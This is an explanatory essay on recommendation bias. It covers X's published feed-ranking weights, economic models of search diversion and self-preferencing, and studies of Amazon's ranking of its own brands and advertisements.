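# Whether recommendation algorithms serve the platform or the user, and how competition changes the incentive

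## Whom does a recommendation algorithm work for?

A recommendation algorithm is software that selects and orders the items a user sees. It produces the feed on a social network, the results on a search engine, the product list in an online shop and the next song on a streaming service. Users need it because nobody can read every post or compare every hotel. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023), in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, point out that people who face a very large number of options use shortcuts, such as taking the highest-ranked one, so the order of a list determines much of what they read and buy.

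Companies that run recommendation algorithms earn most of their money from advertisers, sellers, or the time users spend, and only indirectly from how well a list suits the user. This makes recommendation bias possible, in which a platform departs from the order that would serve the user best because it earns more by doing so. How often this happens, and whether competition between platforms prevents it, depends partly on how the software builds the list.

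### From a few thousand posts to one list

X (formerly Twitter) has published more of its ranking code than any other large platform. X (2026) describes the steps that produce its default "For You" feed in the documentation for its May release.

X's software first gathers candidate posts, including recent ones from accounts the user follows. To find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, a model converts the user's history and every available post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked authors or contain muted words. A few thousand posts enter this process and 35 reach the screen, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026.

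Next, a neural network uses the user's past behaviour to estimate how likely the user is to react to each candidate post in each of many ways. The May documentation lists fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, reposting, sharing, lingering on the post, following its author, tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. X says it has removed all hand-written rules about what makes a post relevant, so the network learns relevance entirely from users' past behaviour.

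A simple formula then turns the predictions into one number per post:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \text{weight}_i \times P(\text{reaction}_i)$$

People at the company choose the weights. Truman Dickerson, a reporter at Business Insider, read them from the August code, and Social Media Today lists the main ones. Copying a post's link counts for about 20 points, a reply, a quote or a share by direct message for about 5, a follow for 4, a repost for 1 and a like for 0.5. A block counts for −31, "not interested" for −43, a mute for −59 and a report for −234.

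These weights multiply a forecast of how one particular viewer will react, so a single report does not cancel 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), although that figure circulated widely. Reports are rare, and a rare reaction needs a large weight to affect the score at all. This also makes it hard to infer X's motives from the weights. The 20 points for a copied link may mean that X wants people to share its posts on other sites, as Social Media Today infers, but people also copy links far less often than they tap "like", and that alone would call for a larger weight.

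Suppose a user follows two accounts, and each has a new post. Post A is a holiday photo from a friend who follows the user back, and Post B is a provocative political claim from an account that does not follow the user. The probabilities are invented, and the weights are X's from August.

| Reaction | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
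| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 2% | 0.100 | 6% | 0.300 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Score | | | 0.157 | | 0.234 |

Post B comes first entirely because of replies. If only the reply weight *w* changes, post A scores 0.057 + 0.02*w* and post B scores −0.066 + 0.06*w*, so the two tie when *w* is about 3.1. At any lower weight, post A, the photo, comes first, even though the posts and the user's tastes are the same.

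X made a change of this kind in the summer of 2026, raising the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts whose author and viewer follow each other. This would lift post A to 0.457 and put it well ahead. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained the change in a message that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). He said the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke anger to draw responses), because angry replies led the system to show people more of the same. Bier called the change a fifteenfold boost, but on the blogger's reading the code adds 15 points to a base of 5, a fourfold increase. Bier also said ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Engadget's writer saw no such fall in their own feed, but that is only an anecdote, so the size of the effect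 is still uncertain.

X adjusts the weighted sums before settling the final order of posts. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author (the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%) and cuts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by a quarter. It can also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around the fifteenth slot. Advertisements are added last, and the software that inserts them also moves ordinary posts around so that each advertisement appears next to content the advertiser would consider safe.

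### What the published code leaves out

VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) noted that X withheld the weights when it first released this system's code in January 2026. X included them in the August release. In a TechCrunch interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that outsiders could now run parts of the ranking system themselves.

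X has still not published its live prediction model. Its May release included a miniature version for demonstration, but *What's missing* (2026), a set of anonymous notes on the August code, lists the working model's learned parameters among the omissions. Anyone can now see that a reply counts for 5 points, but not why the model gives a particular user a 6% chance of replying to a particular post. This is a serious gap, because if the model has learned to favour some kind of author, the published code won't show it.

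The same notes list the advertising auction as absent. Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised in January to publish the code that selects both ordinary and advertising posts, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X has since released the code that positions advertisements in the feed, but not the code that chooses which ones to show. Because that choice brings in the money, the missing code would be the most useful for understanding the platform's incentives.

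Outsiders also cannot confirm that the live service runs the published code, as several Slashdot commenters immediately complained. The weights also keep changing. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracked the releases with an AI model's help and found that by about early December the weight on a like had risen to 0.708, while the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. On those weights post B still beats post A, but its lead shrinks from 0.077 to 0.031. Mick also found that X had begun checking for posts that fish for replies, apparently to remove their reply points, but could not tell whether the penalty was in force because one switch was missing from the public code.

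The releases therefore show the form of the objective X maximises and roughly how much weight it gives each reaction. Researchers still have to study the live feed to learn what users receive. One team that did so found that X put engagement (measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time) above all else, according to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026).

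### A chain of agents

Users of a recommendation algorithm face what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose conduct is hard to observe.

Hidden action occurs when an agent does things the principal cannot see. A user of X sees 35 posts and none of the thousands that were not selected. If the feed is dull, the cause could be a lack of interesting posts that day, a bad prediction or deliberate bias, and the user cannot tell which. Hidden information occurs when the agent knows things relevant to the choice that the principal does not. A booking site knows what commission each hotel pays and how many guests complained. Publishing the algorithm's weights reduces hidden action somewhat, at least for people who can read code, but it does not reveal the commission.

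The user relies on the platform, which in turn relies on a second agent, an algorithm that learns to hit a measurable target. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) compares this with the problem of making an AI system act on its principal's values. Most recommendation algorithms maximise easily measured quantities, such as advertisement clicks or time spent, which match users' interests only imperfectly. The paper cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a goal.

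A bad list can come from either link. The platform may want something other than what the user wants, or it may want to please the user but have an algorithm that optimises a poor measure of what pleases them. X's ragebait could be a case of either. On a charitable reading, the company rewarded replies because it wanted conversation, and angry replies counted too. A sceptic would point out that Bier said the company was aware of the problem, and that angry users still see advertisements. The distinction matters because a rival can give a platform a reason to want better rankings, but that doesn't give it a better way to measure them.

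Fletcher and colleagues show that a recommendation algorithm can serve users poorly even when the platform intends to serve them well. An algorithm that learns from past clicks tends to favour items that are already popular, because its own earlier recommendations produced many of those clicks, and its new recommendations produce more. Users may be worse off as a result, but this counts as recommendation bias in the sense used here only if the platform lets it continue because it is profitable.

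### Others with a claim on the list

*Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) identifies three kinds of stakeholder in how items are ranked: the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers who supply the items, and the platform itself. It also gives a formal test for an algorithm that serves only the user. If the user's recorded response to item *i* (a rating, a click, a purchase) is at least as favourable as the response to item *j*, *i* must score at least as high as *j*. Once the score includes other parties' interests, that condition no longer holds in general, and the score is no longer an estimate of what the user prefers.

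X's feed fails the test in several places. It boosts small accounts, which serves creators who want an audience, and rearranges posts around advertisements, which serves the companies that buy them. Not every such departure hurts users, though. Showing a newcomer's post may give one reader a slightly worse item today but help maintain a healthy supply of posts next year. In some markets, users' interests also conflict with each other. If a site recommends the same attractive job to everybody, the recommendation is worse for each applicant because more people compete for the job.

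Which stakeholder has the most influence on a recommendation algorithm depends mostly on who pays the platform. A platform funded by advertising sells its users' attention, so it gains when they stay longer and tolerate more advertisements. A platform that takes a commission on each sale or booking gains from promoting the item with the higher price or commission rate when two items are equally suitable. A subscription service collects a flat fee, so it gains from keeping subscribers and from steering them to material that costs it little.

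### What the user wants

The definition of recommendation bias refers to "the order that would serve the user best", which can mean at least three things.

Revealed preference is what a user's behaviour suggests the user wants. Clicks, watch time, purchases and bookings measure it, as do experiments that record whether people stay longer after a platform changes its ranking. Stated preference is what users say they want when asked, for example in surveys about particular posts or products. Considered judgement is what users would endorse if they knew the relevant facts and had reflected on them with some time away from the screen. No routine data capture it directly. The nearest evidence probably comes from asking people again after time away from a platform, or from seeing which settings they choose when they have time to think.

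Post B shows how much these can differ. The user writes an angry reply, which counts as strong interest, but says in a survey that they would rather not see such posts. A month later they might regret the evening they spent arguing, or be glad to have known that the claim was going around.

X's score rests almost entirely on revealed preference. "Not interested" is a partial exception, since tapping it is both a behaviour and a statement. On Mick's reading, bookmarking a post earns no points, though a bookmark is arguably a note to one's later self. Ignoring revealed preference would also cause problems. Abdollahpouri and colleagues discuss health recommendations, where short-term preferences and long-term well-being often conflict, and warn against suggesting items too far from what the user likes, however healthy.

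Most research on recommendation assumes that users have one well-defined set of preferences, as Fletcher and colleagues acknowledge. This assumption is often tolerable for shopping, because an overpriced kettle is a bad buy on all three readings of what a user wants. It is much less reliable for social feeds, where a study that finds a feed "gives people what they want" may be right about what they click on but wrong about what they want in other senses.

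### No contract, but a way out

One can object that users aren't principals. The platform has no contract with them to rank in their interest, and many of them pay nothing. Advertisers, by contrast, pay for placements and can insist on getting them. On this view, a feed is somewhat like a billboard, and users have little reason to expect impartial advice from it.

But the framing applies whenever users rely on a platform whose interests differ from theirs, even without a contract, and the problem is worse when the platform's conduct is hidden. Economists analyse voters as principals even though voters sign nothing with their representatives. Platforms also invite users to rely on them. Meta's *Ranking and content* describes Facebook's goal as showing people posts that they "find valuable". The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that a platform owes its users the best possible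 ranking, in law or in morals. The framing doesn't show that; it only helps predict how rankings will drift and what might prevent it.

The main constraint on platforms might be that users can leave, wholly or in part. The strength of this threat depends on whether users single-home, using one platform exclusively, or multi-home, using several side by side. A traveller who checks two booking sites for the same trip may notice that the top hotel on one is missing from the other, and can easily make the next booking elsewhere. Someone whose friends are all on one social network has no second list to compare and faces a switching cost, because leaving means giving up contacts, history and a trained feed. Many people multi-home for some services, such as flights, and single-home for others, such as social networks.

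## How far will a platform without rivals bend its ranking?

Even when a platform has no rivals, its users can stop visiting, which limits how badly it can treat them. Economists call this limit the participation constraint. How much it protects users depends on how many are close to leaving and on what the platform earns from those who stay.

*Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) studies one way a platform can bend its ranking. Search diversion means showing people something they did not come for before what they came for, because doing so earns revenue. Supermarkets do it by putting bread and milk at the back of the store. Netflix's software did something similar by recommending another film when the one that best suited a customer was out of stock.

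Diversion earns the platform more per visit but makes visiting less attractive, so fewer people come. Hagiu and Jullien also found two further motives for diversion. It can send customers to unpopular shops that would otherwise not pay to be listed, and it can change each shop's mix of customers in a way that pushes prices down.

### The model with one platform

*Search Diversion and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) later added people's decision whether to visit the platform. Its single-platform version is simple enough to solve by hand. The calculation below uses the model with invented numbers, so it is not an estimate for any real company.

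Visitors want one piece of content, which is worth *u* to them. With probability *s* the platform shows them an advertisement first, and otherwise it takes them straight to the content. Looking at either one costs a visitor *c* in time and attention. This cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and people learn theirs only after they arrive. A visitor expects to look at 1 + *s* things, so it is worth starting only if *c* is at most *u*/(1 + *s*). Everyone else gives up. Before people know their own *c*, a visit is therefore worth

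$$V(s) = \int_0^{u/(1+s)} \bigl(u - (1+s)c\bigr)\,dc = \frac{u^2}{2(1+s)}$$

People also differ in their distance from the platform, which can represent taste, habit or the effort of getting there. Distance *x* is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and reduces the value of a visit by *tx*, so a person visits if V(*s*) is at least *tx*. The share of people who visit is *k*/(1 + *s*), capped at 1, where *k* = *u*²/(2*t*).

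The platform earns 1 from a view of the content and *r* from a view of the advertisement. A fraction *u*/(1 + *s*) of visitors choose to look, so revenue per visitor is *u*(1 + *rs*)/(1 + *s*). Profit is this revenue multiplied by the share of people who visit.

Suppose first that some people stay away. Profit is then proportional to (1 + *rs*)/(1 + *s*)², and its derivative has the same sign as *r* − 2 − *rs*. Profit is therefore highest when *s* is 1 − 2/*r*, or zero if *r* is at most 2. If an advertisement is worth four times as much as content, the most profitable *s* is 0.5.

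Now suppose everyone visits and would still visit if *s* rose a little. More diversion then loses the platform no visits, so only revenue per visitor matters, and that rises with *s* whenever *r* is above 1. The platform therefore raises *s* until the most distant person is about to leave, at *s* = *k* − 1, or until every visitor sees the advertisement first.

With *u* = 0.6, *t* = 0.1 and *r* = 4, *k* is 1.8:

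| Diversion *s* | Value of a visit | People who visit | Visitors who look | Revenue per visitor | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 100% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 100% | 40% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 100% | 33% | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 90% | 30% | 1.50 | 1.35 |

The platform chooses 0.8. After the cost of distance, the average person gets 0.05 from the platform, compared with 0.13 if it never diverted anyone.

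In this example, the platform's choice depends more on whether people are about to leave than on how lucrative the advertisements are. If *r* were only 1.5, a platform that lost visitors with every increase in *s* would not divert at all. But with *k* at 1.8, nobody leaves until *s* reaches 0.8, so the platform raises *s* to 0.8 even when *r* is 1.5.

Better content doesn't necessarily help users either. If *u* rises from 0.6 to 0.62, *k* rises to about 1.92 and the platform raises *s* to 0.92. A visit is still worth 0.10, because that is all it takes to keep the most distant person, and the platform collects the whole improvement. (This holds while *k* is between 1.5 and 2. Above 2 the platform has no diversion left to add, and users keep further gains.)

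The model assumes that people know *s* before they visit and that the platform cannot raise it once they arrive. These are strong assumptions for a ranking that nobody outside the company can see.

Hagiu and Jullien compare their result with websites of the time. Google's search engine, which earned nothing from ordinary results, put sponsored links at the top and side of the page. Google Shopping, which earned referral fees on the products people were looking for, put its sponsored links at the bottom. The comparison fits the prediction that diversion rises with *r*, but it is weak evidence because Hagiu and Jullien chose it as an illustration.

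Hagiu and Jullien also consider a platform that can charge for access. It can collect any extra value it gives users, so it chooses the *s* that maximises revenue per visitor plus the value of a visit. They prove that charging reduces diversion only if the most profitable fee isn't negative. They contrast The New York Times, which charged a subscription and carried moderate advertising, with Forbes, which was free and made readers click through full-page advertisements.

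A negative fee can take the form of points or free extras that cost the platform money. If revenue and users' value are in the same units, the platform in the table would do best by setting *s* to 1 and paying each visitor 0.01, which keeps everyone and raises profit to 1.49. The advertisement earns so much more than the content that the platform profits more from showing it and compensating users for the annoyance than from sparing them. So being able to charge users doesn't by itself make a platform serve them better.

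### When a worse match helps buyers

The discussion so far has treated the content as fixed. When sellers can change their prices or quality in response to the ranking, a ranking that departs from the best match can leave buyers better off.

*How to Mismatch Consumers* (2026) gives an example with one seller, no production costs, and buyers whose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every buyer can see the product, the seller charges 0.50. If the platform hides it from buyers who value it between 0.65 and 0.75, it excludes a tenth of all buyers, all of whom would have bought at 0.50. With fewer buyers left who would pay a high price, the seller does best by charging 0.45. The excluded buyers lose 0.02 in total and the others gain slightly more, so consumer surplus (what buyers are willing to pay minus what they do pay) rises from 0.125 to about 0.126.

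That is a gain of 1%, but some people miss out on the product as a result, despite wanting it more than many of those who got it. A platform that cared only about buyers' total surplus might still do it. This wouldn't be recommendation bias, since the platform isn't doing it for the money, but it means that a poor match is not in itself evidence of harm.

*A Model of Biased Intermediation* (De Cornière and Taylor, 2019) considers a platform that has a selfish motive because it owns one of two competing sellers. The platform ranks its own products above equally good rivals, a practice called self-preferencing. Some buyers know both offers and choose for themselves. The rest follow the platform's recommendation, and the platform sends them to its own seller when they are nearly indifferent between the two.

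The favoured seller can now count on more customers, so it has more reason to raise its profit per customer. This can hurt or help buyers, depending on how the seller does it. De Cornière and Taylor call payoffs conflicting when a better deal for the buyer means less profit per customer, as when sellers compete only on price. The favoured seller then charges more. Payoffs are congruent when a better deal for the buyer goes with more profit per customer. This might be true of a free website if advertisers pay more to appear beside better articles. Extra readers then make it worthwhile to hire better writers, because the writers' pay doesn't depend on how many people read them.

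In this model, bias sends buyers to the wrong seller more often. When payoffs conflict, the favoured seller's offer also gets worse, so buyers are always worse off. When payoffs are congruent, the favoured seller's offer improves but the rival's gets worse, so buyers may gain or lose overall.

In the version of the model where sellers choose both price and quality, the formulas imply that bias helps buyers only in a fairly narrow range, where quality is cheap to improve and the sellers are close substitutes. The result depends on *C*, which measures how steeply the cost of quality rises, multiplied by *t*, which here measures how strongly buyers' tastes favor one seller over the other. Payoffs are congruent when *Ct* is below 0.5. But if all buyers follow the recommendation, bias raises consumer surplus only when *Ct* is below 0.4, and the equilibrium is stable only when *Ct* is above a third.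 The range shrinks further if some buyers choose for themselves.

De Cornière and Taylor find that splitting the platform from its seller, or alerting buyers to the bias, helps only when payoffs conflict, and that forcing the platform to give both sellers equal prominence never helps. Payoffs are probably closer to conflict for hotel rooms and kettles, because price matters so much to buyers, and more likely to be congruent for advertising-funded news and video.

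### Bad recommendations to buyers who know the odds

*Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) shows that a monopolist can profit from recommending bad matches even when buyers know exactly how often it does so.

Suppose a platform sells a new product that costs 60 to make. Of 100 potential buyers, 60 are flexible and value it at 80 whatever its details. The other 40 are picky. It is worth 100 to the 20 whom it suits and nothing to the 20 whom it doesn't, and only the platform can tell them apart. Everyone who buys through the platform pays the same price. (These numbers are invented, but the method is Peitz and Sobolev's.)

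An honest platform recommends the product to the 20 picky buyers it suits and charges 80, so that the flexible buyers buy it too. It sells 80 units and makes 1,600. The product is worth 100 to each of the picky buyers, but the platform can't raise the price without losing the flexible ones.

It can, however, make the recommendation less reliable. Suppose it also recommends the product to 5 of the 20 picky buyers it doesn't suit. A picky buyer who sees a recommendation now has a 20 in 25 chance of a good match, so the product is worth 80 on average, exactly its price. All 25 buy it, and profit rises to 1,700. In general, the share of bad matches that the platform recommends is

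$$\beta^* = \frac{v_h - v_m}{v_m - v_l}$$

where $v_h$ and $v_l$ are the values of a good and a bad match to a picky buyer, and $v_m$ is the value to a flexible one. Here that is 20/80, or a quarter.

No buyer was misled about the odds, but five paid 80 for something useless to them. This result depends on the mix of buyers. If all were picky, the platform would earn more by recommending honestly and charging 100.

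An obvious response is to ban such recommendations. Peitz and Sobolev find that this can backfire, and the reason is a second sales channel, such as the seller's own website. It offers no recommendations and is less convenient, which costs a buyer 10 in the example. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated recommendations, everyone pays 80 | 1,700 | 0 | 1,700 |
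| Honest recommendations, everyone pays 80 | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest recommendations, picky buyers pay 100, flexible buyers pay 70 on the website | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 |

If the platform makes the product itself, the ban works. Without inflation, its best option is to serve everyone at 80, and buyers gain 400.

Suppose instead that a separate seller sets the prices and the platform takes a share of the profit made on the platform. Under the ban, the seller is tempted to charge picky buyers 100 and send the flexible ones to its website. To prevent this, the platform would have to leave the seller three-quarters of the profit and keep only 400. It earns more by taking nearly all of the 800 from picky buyers and letting the flexible ones buy on the website. The total falls from 1,700 to 1,400, and buyers still get nothing.

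In this example, the ban backfires by lowering the total if between about 30% and 57% of buyers are picky. Below that range it works, and above it the platform wouldn't inflate recommendations anyway. Buyers never lose from the ban in Peitz and Sobolev's model, though, and sometimes they gain, so someone who mainly cares whether recommendations serve users has little reason to oppose it on these grounds.

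This result depends partly on the assumption that buyers know the odds. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) compares buyers who understand a platform's ranking with buyers who don't. The platform earns more from a new product than from a familiar one. If buyers don't understand the ranking, the platform's preferred outcome is for the new product always to come first.

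Understanding the ranking helps buyers who think the new product has a moderate chance of suiting them, because the platform then has to make first place informative. It can hurt buyers who think the new product probably won't suit them. To get them to look further, the platform sometimes puts the familiar product first precisely when the new one would be better. Buyers who understand the ranking take this as a hint to keep looking, but those too busy to do so end up with the wrong product.

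### A monopolist that wants its customers back

A platform might limit how far it bends its ranking because unhappy customers don't return. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (Li, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models this with a platform that maximises its revenue (advertising payments plus a percentage of each sale) plus θ times consumer surplus. A high θ represents a platform that highly values keeping its customers.

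The platform ranks products by a score that rises with quality and advertising and falls with price:

$$\text{score} = e^{\,a \times \text{quality} \;-\; b \times \text{price}} \times \text{advertising boost}$$

The platform chooses the weights *a* and *b*, neither of which can be negative. Sellers then decide how much to advertise and what to charge, and buyers inspect products one at a time until they find one good enough.

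Li and colleagues prove that even a platform with a high θ never does best by rewarding both quality and low prices, although buyers like both. At least with two levels of quality and finite weights, the best ranking sets *a* or *b*, or both, to zero. Starting from any ranking that rewards both, the platform can reduce *b* slightly, so that all sellers raise their prices, and adjust *a* so that more purchases go to the better product. It can choose these changes to leave buyers exactly as well off as before. The platform then collects its percentage on higher prices, and its advertising receipts don't fall. Because consumer surplus hasn't changed, the argument holds for any θ.

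So a platform that wants to keep its customers may give them more satisfaction, but it will still provide any given level of satisfaction in whatever way is most profitable.

Real shops may not behave this way. Li and colleagues note that Amazon lists price, delivery speed and customers' satisfaction after purchase among its search signals, which suggests that it rewards both low prices and quality. Amazon may be maximising something else, or the model may leave out something important. For example, the model has no rival platforms and doesn't cover what happens if low-quality sellers quit because they lose too much business.

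The same model also shows that a ranking is hard to judge by its weights. Giving low prices more weight can raise every price in the market, even though it seems to favor buyers. The extra weight moves visits away from better but more expensive products. Buyers then expect to gain less from looking further, so they settle sooner, and sellers can charge them more.

### Who restrains the platform

In the search diversion example, the platform stops at 0.8 because the most distant person already gains nothing from visiting. Everyone closer would tolerate more diversion, and they are spared it only because the platform uses the same *s* for everybody.

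This makes the participation constraint quite sensitive to what people could do instead. The example assumed that staying away is worth nothing. Suppose it is worth 0.02, perhaps because people can go directly to a hotel's own website. The most distant person now needs a visit worth 0.12 rather than 0.10, and the platform's best choice falls from 0.8 to 0.5. An alternative worth only a ninth of an undiverted visit has removed more than a third of the diversion, and it has done so even for people who would never use it. (If the alternative is a second platform that also diverts, Hagiu and Jullien find that the effect can go in either direction.)

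Personalised ranking could remove much of this protection. A platform could use behavioural data, such as how often someone opens the app, to estimate how close each user is to leaving, and then choose a separate *s* for each one. In the original example, with no outside alternative, the nearest 90% of users would see the advertisement first on every visit. Only the most distant 10% would see it less often, because they would otherwise leave.

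## Do shops, booking sites and streaming services favour what pays them more?

A platform can often profit by ranking products that earn it more above ones its users would prefer. It is hard to tell whether real platforms do this, because the product that earns a platform the most may also be the one its users like best.

### Telling bias from quality

Researchers have tried several ways to work out whether Amazon favours its own products in search results, for example when its own batteries come third and a similarly priced rival comes seventh.

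The simplest test for favouritism is to control for whatever shoppers can see. Researchers use a statistical model to estimate how price, star rating, number of reviews and delivery speed affect a product's position, then check whether Amazon's brands rank higher than those features predict. But Amazon has data that the researchers lack. For example, it might rank a battery highly because people who click on it often buy it. Controls can also hide some of the favouritism, for example if Amazon's brands have many reviews because Amazon has always ranked them highly.

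Sales can reflect product qualities that researchers can't observe directly. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) call a ranking biased if another order could have left buyers and sellers better off (formally, if the outcome lies below the frontier that maximises a weighted sum of their surpluses). By this measure, if a platform's own book sells less than a rival's in an equally prominent place, the platform has probably ranked its own book too high. But platforms rarely share sales figures. Sales also show only what people chose to buy, so a product that disappoints them once it arrives can still pass the test.

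Researchers can also compare rankings before and after a change in the law. Products rarely get much better or worse overnight, so a sudden change in their positions probably comes from the algorithm. This method measures the change in favouritism rather than its level, and it can't separate the effects of several things that happened at once.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by hiding certain products from randomly chosen shoppers and seeing what they pick instead. But these experiments usually last only weeks, and researchers still need a model of what shoppers value to estimate how much shoppers gain or lose.

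### Amazon's own brands

Amazon sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside other companies' products. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record 3,019 searches by 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in 2022. Within a search, Amazon's brands appeared 6.2 positions higher than other products. With controls for price, reviews, delivery, availability and how well the product's title matched the search, the advantage was 3.8 positions. A paid advertisement moved a product up 6.6 positions. Well-known brands such as Duracell and Pampers had no clear advantage, so brand recognition alone probably doesn't explain the result.

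Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, found a much larger advantage of 24 positions. Waldfogel ran 100 popular searches every week on 22 national Amazon sites between June 2023 and March 2024, which produced 8.2 million usable listings. The two estimates differ partly because Waldfogel kept about 150 results per search, roughly twice as many as the shoppers in the other study saw, so products could be further apart. Waldfogel also controlled for fewer factors.

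Neither number isolates bias. Waldfogel made the same calculation for 142 other brands and found that Amazon's advantage was among the largest, but Duracell, Kleenex and Sony also ranked far higher than their prices and ratings predicted. Amazon doesn't own any of those brands, so some of the advantage for Amazon's products could also reflect qualities missing from the data.

Amazon's ranking advantage fell from about 30 positions to about 20 in October 2023, while other major brands stayed where they were. On September 6, the European Commission had named Amazon a gatekeeper, the European Union's term for the largest platforms. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products above similar ones from other sellers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon later that month.

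In a later version of the paper, *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (2024), Waldfogel found that about three-quarters of the change came from Amazon's choice of which products to show at all. The share of available Amazon-brand products that appeared in the top 150 or so fell from nearly 55% to roughly 45%, while the share for other products stayed at about 57%. Amazon was discontinuing some of its brands at the time, but these figures include only products still on sale.

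This is strong evidence that Amazon changed how it ranked its own brands for reasons other than their quality. It is weaker evidence about the Digital Markets Act, because the drop also occurred outside the EU and came shortly after the FTC's lawsuit. Amazon said in a March 2024 compliance report that its ranking models don't distinguish between its own products and other sellers'. That could have been true by then, but it doesn't explain why only Amazon's brands had fallen abruptly five months earlier.

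We also can't tell from the drop where a neutral ranking would have put these products. Amazon may have removed all of its favouritism or only some of it. It may even have overcorrected and pushed down products that deserved their places, since it was facing two regulators and had reason to be cautious.

### Would shoppers gain from a neutral ranking?

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay then tested how Amazon's brands affect shoppers in an experiment described in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025). They asked 1,549 people to choose household products on Amazon and add them to a wish list. One in three participants received an item from their list, which gave everyone a reason to choose carefully. The browser extension hid Amazon's brands from one group, hid an equal number of random products from a second group, and left the third group's results unchanged.

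About 9% of the products the third group chose were Amazon brands. People who couldn't see those brands chose products with similar prices and star ratings but about 30% fewer reviews. They didn't search more or visit other shops more often.

Farronato and colleagues used these choices to estimate what shoppers value, then simulated several changes:

| Simulated change | Effect on consumer surplus |
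|---|---|
| Remove Amazon's brands | −5.5% |
| Remove the same number of products at random | −3.2% |
| Move Amazon's brands down four positions | −0.3% |

The platform's own products ranked four positions higher than their visible features could explain. About half of that advantage disappeared once the model allowed for how much shoppers seemed to like the products, leaving roughly two positions of apparent self-preferencing. Removing that remaining advantage didn't help shoppers on average either.

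This happens because tastes differ. In a survey, participants valued an Amazon product at $1.75 less than a comparable $25 product on average, but a sizeable group preferred Amazon's. When Amazon's brands move down for everybody, this group loses slightly more than the others gain. Moving them down only for people who don't like them might work better, but the simulations didn't test this. Farronato and colleagues found no sign that Amazon varied its results by shoppers' demographics, so there may be room to tailor them more.

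I would take the 5.5% less literally than the direction of the result. The model takes shoppers' average sensitivity to price from sellers' reported margins rather than from the experiment, and it lets sellers change their prices but not their products. If favouritism discourages rivals from improving what they sell, the harm would take longer to appear. Participants also joined between June and early October 2023, so the experiment mostly describes Amazon before the drop that Waldfogel found. (Fradkin took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after finishing the research.)

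Other evidence on Amazon is mixed. *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm* (Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025), a policy brief funded by the Norwegian Competition Authority, describes a study by Jürgensmeier and Skiera that found little evidence of systematic self-preferencing across three of Amazon's national sites. The study measured products' total visibility rather than their positions in particular searches. The brief also describes research by Lee and Musolff on the Buy Box, the default offer on a product page when several sellers stock the same item. They found that Amazon biases it towards its own offers, but that this deters few sellers from entering.

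### Advertisements in the search results

Amazon's own brands are a small part of what its shoppers see. In the 2022 searches that returned at least one of them, they made up 5% of listings, while advertisements made up 23%. Being advertised raised a product about 8 positions in those searches, compared with 3 for being an Amazon brand. If Amazon's results serve shoppers badly, advertising is a more likely cause than Amazon favouring its own brands. But the positions alone don't show that advertising makes the results worse, because sellers have good reason to advertise products that searchers will want.

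The FTC alleges in its lawsuit that many of the advertisements were irrelevant and that Amazon knew it. According to the complaint, Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, told executives to accept more "defects", Amazon's internal term for irrelevant advertisements, because advertising brought in billions of dollars. GeekWire quotes a passage alleging that executives privately acknowledged it had become "almost impossible" for good unpaid results to beat "barely relevant sponsored content". Fortune (2023) reported the FTC's claim that the number of advertisements returned by one search on a phone rose fivefold in a year.

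Amazon disputes these allegations. In a response reported by WRAL TechWire, it mentioned the filters shoppers can use to refine their results, and said the research firm Kantar had found its advertising the most useful and relevant to customers. That finding could be true without answering the complaint, because Amazon's advertisements could be more relevant than other companies' and still push down better search results.

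If the FTC proves its claims, the company's conduct would be a fairly pure case of search diversion. Ranking data can show an irrelevant advertisement near the top, but that might be a mistake. An internal instruction to accept more such advertisements would show that the company had weighed the harm to shoppers against the revenue.

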